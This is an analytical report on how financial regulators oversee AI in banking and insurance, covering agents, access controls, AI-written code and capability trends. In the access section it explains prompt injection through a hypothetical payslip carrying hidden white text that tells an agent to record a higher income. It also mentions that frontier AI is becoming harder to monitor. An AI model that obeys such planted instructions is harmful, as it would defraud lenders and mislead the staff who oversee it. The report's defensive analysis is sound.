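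The SR 26-2 guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The agencies told banks to rely on their general risk management to decide what controls these tools need. An American bank that uses an AI agent to process loan applications must still control it, but the guidance doesn't describe adequate control.

The exclusion is defensible because banks often can't check generative AI against later events as they would an ordinary model. Requiring banks to treat it like one could have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. But if American banks have a similar mix of AI to UK firms, SR 26-2 leaves out more than half of their AI systems.

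The agencies also state that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Rules they adopted in 2021, which SR 26-2 cites, already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the statement changes less than it seems to. But banks had treated SR 11-7 as close to a requirement, and a prominent reminder that it never was one may lead some to spend less on validation.

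Examiners can still act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Suppose a bank has never validated its model for predicting loan defaults. An examiner must argue that the omission endangers the bank or breaks a law, because the guidance's recommendation to validate models isn't enough grounds to object. Danger to the bank is easy to show if the model sets the terms of $40 billion in loans, but hard to show if it covers $20 million, even if the model wrongly refuses hundreds of people.

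Consumer law offers those people some protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants the right to know the specific reasons a lender refused them. A bank whose staff can't explain the model's scores could break that law, regardless of its size or the terms of SR 26-2.

American examiners are still interested in AI. They were reportedly asking banks about it in June 2026, and state supervisors published examination questions in September. Banks that know the questions in advance have a reason to prepare good answers, even if the questions aren't based on a rule. Outsiders will learn little about the answers, which generally stay confidential.

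| Authority | Main response | What a firm risks by ignoring it | Generative AI and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRA | Letter of April 2026, under existing standards | Stronger supervision and possibly enforcement | Covered |
| MAS | Guidelines of October 2026, fully applicable in October 2028 | A worse risk assessment by MAS | Covered, with a consultation on agents in 2027 |
| UK regulators | Existing rules, with examples of good and poor practice | Enforcement of the existing rules | Covered by the existing rules |
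| US bank agencies | SR 26-2, April 2026 | Nothing for that alone, but action over unsafe practices or breaches of law | Excluded |
| FSB | 12 voluntary practices, October 2026 | Nothing directly | Covered |

### Lighter treatment or firmer rules

Michelle Bowman is among the most senior advocates of a light approach. In a November 2024 speech, before she became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, she argued that regulators need not rush to regulate AI and should focus on the risks of particular uses rather than on the technology. On that view, a bank should be able to use AI to sort its mail without the checks it would apply to a lending model. She also worried that too much caution could push AI out of the regulated banking system.

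In a letter to Bowman, chair of the FSB committee responsible for the 12 practices, GFMA asked the FSB to keep the practices principles-based and avoid prescriptive requirements. IIF, a global association of financial institutions, used its *Response to Consultation* to welcome the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can create risks. It also wanted the final report to mention defensive uses, such as AI that detects fraud and scams. Both associations represent firms that would bear the cost of stricter rules, but the point about fraud is sound, since customers lose money while a good detector is awaiting approval.

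A uniform rule would also stop some harmless uses. If independent validation costs $20,000, a firm won't pay to validate a document sorter that saves it $5,000 a year and can do nothing worse than misfile a letter. It would give up the sorter and the savings, and customers would be no safer.

Supporters of firmer rules can point to competition, which the lender with the black-box model in ASIC's review gave as a reason to keep expanding its use of AI. A lender that spends six months on testing bears the cost immediately, while a rival that skips the testing may not suffer for years, if ever. A binding rule requires both to test. It also helps small firms negotiate with suppliers, because a supplier that would refuse one lender's request for test results may agree if every lender must obtain them.

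Voluntary practices are also most likely to be followed by the firms that need them least. A bank that compares its governance with the FSB's 12 practices already has staff who read FSB reports. The two firms furthest behind in ASIC's review had not considered whether AI required changes to their existing controls.

The reviews offer some evidence that firms need clearer rules and some that they need only stricter enforcement. Licensees generally failed to notice that AI marketing could breach Australia's rules on whom a product suits, which suggests that they needed the duty spelled out. By contrast, most of the institutions APRA examined knew that its standards applied to AI, but few had put the necessary governance into practice. More guidance would do little for a firm that already knows its duty, but an inspection with a real prospect of a penalty might be more effective.

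ASIC and the industry associations are closer than they sound. ASIC wanted mandatory guardrails only in high-risk settings, and the associations mostly object to prescriptive detail, especially for low-risk AI. Much of the remaining disagreement is about who decides which uses are high-risk. If firms decide, they can avoid the strict controls by understating a use's risk.

A regulator could remove part of that discretion with a short list of uses that always count as high-risk, such as refusing loans or rejecting insurance claims. Firms could keep light controls on everything else. The EU's AI Act similarly lists assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A list will include some harmless cases and miss some new dangers, so a regulator would need to revise it, preferably more often than the US agencies revised SR 11-7, which lasted 15 years.

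### Whether the reviews changed what firms do

There is little public evidence that a review improved firms' oversight. The clearest effect in ASIC's report is that its request for information led one licensee to discover that models were missing from its register. ASIC's questions about bias also led more licensees to show what they had done about it, though the questions may have changed only what licensees told ASIC. The lender that replaced its black-box model did so after its own internal report, so the change can't be attributed to the review.

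MAS's 2024 paper had a clearer effect on regulation. MAS later published guidelines with many of the same themes. The first parts do not apply until October 2027, so most of the guidelines' effect on firms is still to come.

A year after ASIC publicly warned about governance gaps, APRA found gaps at some of the country's largest institutions. This gives little reason to think that ASIC's report had much influence, but it does not prove that the warning failed. Some firms may have improved their governance a great deal while their use of AI grew even faster, and firms outside APRA's sample may have responded better.

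Even a follow-up review of ASIC's licensees would be hard to interpret, because 13 of them were planning to strengthen their governance, or had begun to, before ASIC published anything. If ASIC found that all 13 had finished, it would not know how many would have done so anyway.

A regulator could better measure a review's effect by comparing the firms it reviewed with similar firms it didn't. Suppose reviewed firms monitored 50% of their AI systems before the review and 80% two years later, while the other firms went from 50% to 70%. The review would account for about 10 points of the 30-point improvement. That estimate could be too low, because the other firms can also read the published report and act on it. The regulator would have to record the other firms' practices before publishing its findings.

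## What the findings suggest about overseeing more capable systems

Many firms that regulators reviewed struggled to list, explain and monitor AI that mostly predicted a number or drafted text for an employee. Unless something changes, they will probably do worse with more capable systems. The strength of that inference depends on why they struggled.

A firm may control a model loosely because the model hardly matters. The nine licensees in ASIC's review that had no specific AI governance also used little AI, and they may tighten their controls when they use more. If so, their loose control today is weak evidence of how they would handle an AI agent. But a firm that is already trying and failing to control its AI won't find it easier to control more capable AI.

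The reviews contain examples of both. Some licensees mentioned algorithmic bias only when ASIC asked, but could then show that they had dealt with it, so they evidently knew how. By contrast, the licensee with the incomplete register already had a policy and a system for registration. Many of the audit teams that APRA examined lacked the skills to assess AI, and a firm can't acquire those skills just by deciding that AI is important. Failures of ability are the better guide to how firms will oversee more capable systems, and APRA found them at some of Australia's largest institutions.

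### Longer tasks

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks AI can complete in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models. The best public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

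No bank would let an agent work unsupervised on tasks it fails half the time. Under the crude assumption that an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, one that completes 27-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling at the current rate, those 23 minutes would become about four hours within a year.

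Longer tasks would make a reviewer's job much harder. An employee can check 23 minutes of work by rereading a summary and the two or three documents behind it. To check four hours of work on a business loan, they might have to reopen 60 documents and reconsider dozens of small choices, such as which debts the agent ignored as already repaid. Reviewers who already can't keep up with the number of outputs would also have more to read in each one.

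The growth rate of the task lengths is better established than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62.

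Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than these tests. He compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times the companies' figures. If he is right, firms have more time to prepare, but also more reason to worry that a manager will see a benchmark result and give an agent work it can't yet do.

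Few firms say they have gone that far. DIGIT reports that 2% of UK firms have broadly autonomous agents. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. The two reports may not conflict, because the 46% of UK firms whose agents act within set rules could also say that their agents have autonomy. A supervisor would learn more by asking how long an agent runs, and what it can change, before a person looks at its work.

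### Access to other systems

APRA found that firms had not yet adapted their access controls to AI agents. These controls typically assume that each user is an employee with a job, a manager and a leaving date. A bank grants the access the job requires and withdraws it when the employee leaves. An agent may have no job, manager or leaving date. If it runs under the login of the employee who started it, it has all of that employee's permissions, and the log records its actions under the employee's name.

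Access rights also rely on people being slow. A loan officer might have permission to open any of 40,000 customer files and change the repayment dates, because the bank can't predict who will call. At 30 files a day, the officer would need more than five years to open them all. An agent with the same login could open one every second and finish overnight, so one mistaken instruction could affect every borrower.

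Outsiders can exploit this access as well. APRA observed attack routes including the manipulation of agents and prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that an AI system reads. For example, a loan applicant could add white text to a payslip with an instruction to record a higher income. If the system only reads documents, the result would be one wrong number that a loan officer might notice, but an agent with permission to approve loans could pay out the money.

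*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the UK regulator is mainly concerned about agents that do more than give information and can move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA needs to address this wider group because a customer's agent may come from a company that no financial regulator supervises, and the bank would see only the instructions the agent sends.

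Access is also the area where a firm could most easily improve. If the bank's systems refuse every agent that lacks its own registered identity, staff have to register an agent before it can use them. Registration would then keep the inventory complete, at least for agents that need the bank's systems. The bank could also set a separate limit for each agent, such as 50 files an hour, so that it would notice a fault after 50 files instead of 40,000. These controls take engineering work, but much less judgement than deciding whether a credit model is fair.

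### AI-written code

Coding agents were among the most widely deployed types of agent in the 2026 UK survey, according to DIGIT. Before new code goes into use, a bank normally requires someone other than its author to review it, test it and approve its release. APRA found that AI-assisted development was straining these controls.

Better code does not necessarily relieve that strain. In the hypothetical example below, a coding agent halves the rate of faults but lets a team make four times as many changes, and the bank hires no more reviewers. The reviewers then have a quarter of the time for each change, so they catch a smaller share of the faults.

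| | Before | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 100 | 400 |
| Faulty changes | 4% (4) | 2% (8) |
| Share of faults the reviewers catch | 75% | 50% |
| Faults that reach customers | 1 | 4 |

The team could truthfully report that its code had become twice as reliable, while customers experienced four times as many faults.

Weak release controls also undermine the oversight of models. If new code changes how a lender's system converts weekly pay to monthly income, every applicant paid weekly may get a different default score. The model would be the same one the validators approved, so nobody would have a reason to validate it again. APRA expects firms to run robust security tests on AI-generated code, but these would be unlikely to find this kind of fault because it doesn't make the code insecure.

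### Faster change and outputs that are harder to check

Frequent model updates reduce the share of time that a bank uses a validated version. If a bank takes eight weeks to validate a version and the supplier replaces it after 26 weeks, the bank uses a validated version for 18 of the 26 weeks, or 69% of the time. If the supplier replaces it every ten weeks, the share falls to 20%, even if the validators work just as well as before.

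Firms' use of agents has changed just as quickly. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, December 2025) reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. By July, at least 43% of respondents to the UK survey were already using them. Those respondents may be keener on AI than other firms, but a firm that planned its controls around the forecast would probably have introduced them too late.

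Firms are also adopting AI that is harder to explain. Most of the live uses in ASIC's review relied on well-known techniques with interpretable results, whereas deep learning and generative AI made up 32% of those in development. A more capable model may also make mistakes that fewer people can recognise. Almost anyone can spot a garbled letter, but it takes an experienced credit analyst to notice that a fluent 40-page report on a borrower has treated a one-off sale of a building as normal income, and the bank may have bought the tool to reduce its need for analysts.

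Specialists face this difficulty too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier AI systems are weakening. Banks buy these systems, or products built on them, and have less access to the systems than the institute does.

Customers may also find AI harder to check. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA, predicts that retail finance will shift from occasional decisions by people to services that are "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated". Someone who chooses a savings account once a year can remember the choice and complain about it. If an AI agent reconsiders the choice every day, the customer would have to search through 365 decisions a year to find a bad one. Licensees in ASIC's review had no specific arrangements for customers to contest AI decisions.

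Some failures would be invisible to any one firm. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has considered what happens when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information. If 20 funds use agents that each sell 2% of their holdings of a bond after the same news, each fund's monitoring would record a small, sensible sale, but the price could still collapse because all 20 sold within a minute. Better oversight inside firms wouldn't prevent this, so extrapolating from present failures understates the problem.

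### How weak steps combine

Suppose some of a firm's AI uses will harm customers. To stop one through its normal oversight, the firm must have recorded it, rated its risk correctly, monitored it adequately and acted on what the monitoring found. The probabilities in the table are invented because none of the reviews measured them. The 0.67 figure matches the share of uses on the hypothetical register discussed earlier.

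| | Recorded | Rated correctly | Monitored adequately | Acted on | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Much better monitoring | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Every later step perfect | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Every step ten points worse | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 17% |

A firm that usually does each step well would stop fewer than one in three harmful uses of AI. Better monitoring helps less than its cost might suggest. Nothing the firm does after recording its AI uses can raise the share of harmful uses it stops above 67%, because it can't rate or monitor a use it hasn't recorded. If more capable AI made each step only ten percentage points less reliable, that share would fall by almost half.

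Multiplying the four figures assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at the others neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the firm could stop anywhere from none to 67% of harmful uses. It would stop 67% if every failure fell on the same third of those uses, and none if the failures overlapped as little as possible, because the failure rates add up to just over 100% (33 + 20 + 30 + 20).

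In practice failures probably cluster, because a badly run department tends to do everything badly. Suppose half the harmful uses are in a department whose four probabilities are 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, and the other half are in one with 0.44, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.65. The averages match the starting point, but the firm stops 43% of harmful uses instead of 30%. The better department stops 77% and the worse one 8%.

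Capability could divide a firm's AI in a similar way. An agent that exists for two weeks, acts on five systems and runs on a supplier's model is hard to record, rate and monitor, whereas all three are fairly easy for an old default model. A board that saw only the firm-wide figure of 43% might be reassured even though the firm was stopping hardly any harmful agents.

When staff are limited, improving one step can weaken another, and the firm then gains less than the multiplication predicts. If the same three people maintain the inventory and run the monitoring, they monitor less during the month they spend finding 40 missing uses.

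The calculation also leaves out safeguards that don't depend on the inventory, such as customer complaints and payment caps that apply to every agent, listed or not. If such safeguards stopped half of the harmful uses that the four steps missed, the total would rise from 30% to 65%. A firm may therefore gain more from limiting what any agent can do than from perfecting its monitoring of the agents it knows about.

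### How quickly banks closed a similar gap

During the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if another institution failed. The information was spread across systems that different departments had built separately. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded with principles on collecting and reporting risk data, known as BCBS 239. The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply.

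In November 2023, almost eight years after the deadline, the committee reported that only two of 31 of the world's largest banks fully complied with all the principles. These banks had large budgets, and supervisors were pressing them throughout.

Building an AI inventory is similar in some ways to consolidating borrower records. A bank may have one chat assistant under three names in three lists, much as it may have one borrower under different names in five databases. In both cases the bank has to reconcile records whose owners have other priorities, and it sees little benefit until the work is almost complete.

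But the comparison probably makes AI oversight look slower than it will be. A bank could meet most of the principles and still fail the test of full compliance with every one. To pass, many banks had to replace old core systems holding millions of positions, whereas a firm with 300 uses of AI can make a first list of them in a spreadsheet within weeks. Firms have also written AI policies fairly quickly. About half of the licensees ASIC reviewed had already updated their risk policies or procedures for AI by then.

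The Basel record is more worrying for monitoring and access controls, which depend on connecting many systems. If banks took even three years to put these in place, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times at the rate METR measured, to about 1,000 times its present level. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but even one doubling a year would make the tasks eight times as long. American banks have no deadline for overseeing agents, because the US agencies left agents out of their model risk guidance.

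### Using AI to oversee AI

Firms already use AI for some oversight. In ASIC's review, a few licensees were using or developing anomaly-detection models to find internal errors and rule breaches, and to direct internal audit to the areas that most need it. Others analysed transcripts of customer calls to check whether staff had met quality and compliance standards. AI could also search invoices, contracts and code for AI uses missing from a firm's inventory, a tedious task that people do badly.

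AI checkers could make a large difference where volume is the main problem. In the earlier example, the lone reviewer read 200 of 3,000 daily outputs at random and caught about three of the 60 errors. An AI checker that flagged half of the wrong outputs and, mistakenly, 5% of the right ones would flag 177 a day, including 30 that were wrong. The reviewer could read all 177 and, by catching 70% of the errors among them, would stop 21.

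The gain shrinks if the checker misses the same errors as the system it checks. If it flagged only 10% of the 60 wrong outputs each day, the reviewer would stop about four errors a day, slightly more than by reading outputs at random. The lender might also believe that its AI made only six errors a day, unless someone also read some of the unflagged outputs.

AI also seems better at some parts of oversight than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI checker could confirm that a letter states the right repayment date, because there is a record to compare it with. It would be less reliable at judging whether a lender had treated a sick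 borrower fairly, or at deciding what the lender should test next.

Finding problems faster does not help much if people fix them at the old speed. APRA reported that institutions were using AI to look for threats and security weaknesses, but were struggling to repair the weaknesses as fast as they found them. If a bank's AI finds 50 weaknesses a week and its engineers can repair 30, about 1,000 will be waiting after a year. The bank is still better off knowing about them, provided it repairs the most dangerous first. Attackers are using AI too. DIGIT reports that 57% of UK respondents rated the current risk of AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating to the risk over the next one to three years.

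### The case for expecting better

There is a good case that the inference is too gloomy. Firms were mostly careful where a mistake would hurt customers. ASIC found chatbots that gave answers staff had vetted in advance, and claims tools that automated one part of a decision while people remained responsible for the whole. It saw no lender using applicants' social media activity to judge their credit, and nobody using generative AI to write sales messages aimed at a customer's emotional state, although both had happened elsewhere. In the UK survey, few firms had given agents broad autonomy or planned to let them make payments.

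Governance was also better where it mattered most, among heavy users of AI. Eight of the ten in ASIC's sample had relatively mature arrangements, and many of the weaknesses were at firms with little AI to oversee. Much of the AI in the review was less than two years old or still in development. A review of firms' use of email in its second year would also have found gaps, many of which firms closed as they gained experience.

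Finance also has more validators, auditors and supervisors to find such faults than most sectors have. The failures in these reviews are public because a regulator looked for them, which is a sign that oversight was working. The industry is also considering what comes next. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) lists behavioural drift and human oversight at scale among the challenges firms are working on, and it calls for a joint workstream with regulators on governing agents.

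These points make a general collapse of oversight unlikely. Caution is the least reliable of them, because a firm can abandon it much faster than it can build controls. The lender with the black-box model planned to use more AI because it feared its competitors, and two years after ASIC gathered its data, APRA found large institutions moving into customer-facing applications. Experience with email is also a weak precedent, because email did not become ten times more capable each year while firms were learning to control it.

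The optimistic case is strongest for failures that a firm can correct by paying attention, such as forgetting to ask about bias or to tell customers about AI. It is weakest for failures in monitoring, access and audit, because correcting them takes speed and skill, and agents strain these areas most.

### What would settle it

Regulators could test the inference over the next two or three years with records that firms either have or could easily keep.

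| Record | Oversight is falling behind if | Oversight is catching up if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent searches for unlisted AI | Each search finds a larger share missing | The share falls even as firms use more AI |
| Agents' logins | Agents still use employees' logins | Each agent has its own identity and limits |
| Time from an agent's first fault to its suspension | It stays at weeks while agents act in seconds | It falls to hours or minutes |
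| Date a firm first lets agents move money | The firm tests its controls afterwards | The firm has already tested them |
| Faults in released code | They rise with the number of changes | They stay flat or fall |

One year's figures would not be enough, because a firm that starts searching properly will at first find more unlisted AI than one that doesn't search. A fall in reported incidents could mean either that agents had become safer or that firms had stopped noticing incidents. The time a firm takes to suspend a faulty agent is harder to misread, provided the firm uses its logs to work out when the fault began and counts from then, not from when somebody reported it.

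### Other sectors

Finance is somewhat ahead of other sectors in using AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the economy. Larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted it. Both shares are far below the 75% that the Bank of England found in 2024, probably in part because its respondents included many large banks and insurers.

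The findings on inventories should apply well to other industries. AI goes unrecorded in a bank's inventory because suppliers add it to existing software and employees use their own tools. Neither cause is specific to banking, and hospitals and energy companies buy the same office software. Weak supplier contracts are probably a problem in other industries too, because a manufacturer with no model risk team is unlikely to negotiate better access to a supplier's model than a large Australian bank can.

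The findings on monitoring apply less reliably to other sectors, because sectors differ in how soon they learn that a model was wrong. A lender waits a year or more to find out whether a borrower defaults, while a supermarket can check its forecast of demand for bread by the evening. A hospital can compare an AI reading of a scan with a later biopsy. Such checks may make monitoring easier in other sectors than in banks, even with fewer specialists.

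Other sectors also have safeguards that finance lacks. Regulators approve many medical devices before anyone may sell them, and aviation authorities certify aircraft systems before they fly, whereas a bank can usually put a new model into use without outside approval. But medical device approval doesn't cover a hospital's ordinary office software, so a tool that summarises patients' letters may receive no outside check.

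Banks have trouble keeping track of their AI, and less regulated firms probably keep worse records, because few of them have had a regulator ask for a list. But large banks have more AI to track and more old systems to search than a typical firm, so a small manufacturer could have no AI policy and still know about all five of its AI tools. A health or energy regulator could find out how its own sector compares by asking 20 firms for AI inventories and checking each one against the firm's invoices.
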